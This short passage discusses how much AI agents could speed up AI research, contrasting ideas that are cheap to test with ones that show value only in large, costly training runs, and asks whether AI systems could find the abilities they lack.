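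How much AI agents could speed up research depends a lot on how easily ideas can be tested. Anyone with enough chips can see whether a new architecture gives a lower error for the same compute, so agents could try thousands of variations without much judgement. But some ideas show their value only in large models, as the transformer's growing advantage with size suggests. Agents would have to wait for expensive training runs to test those, however many ideas they produced. If an ability has no good test, the agents couldn't tell a success from a failure.

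AI systems could also be unable to help find the idea they are missing. If they lack something like long-term memory, they might be able to work out how to add it, since a researcher with poor memory and good notes can have good ideas. But if they lack the judgement to tell a promising idea from a useless one, or the ability to learn from a handful of results, they lack what a researcher would use to find the missing idea, and people will probably have to find it themselves.
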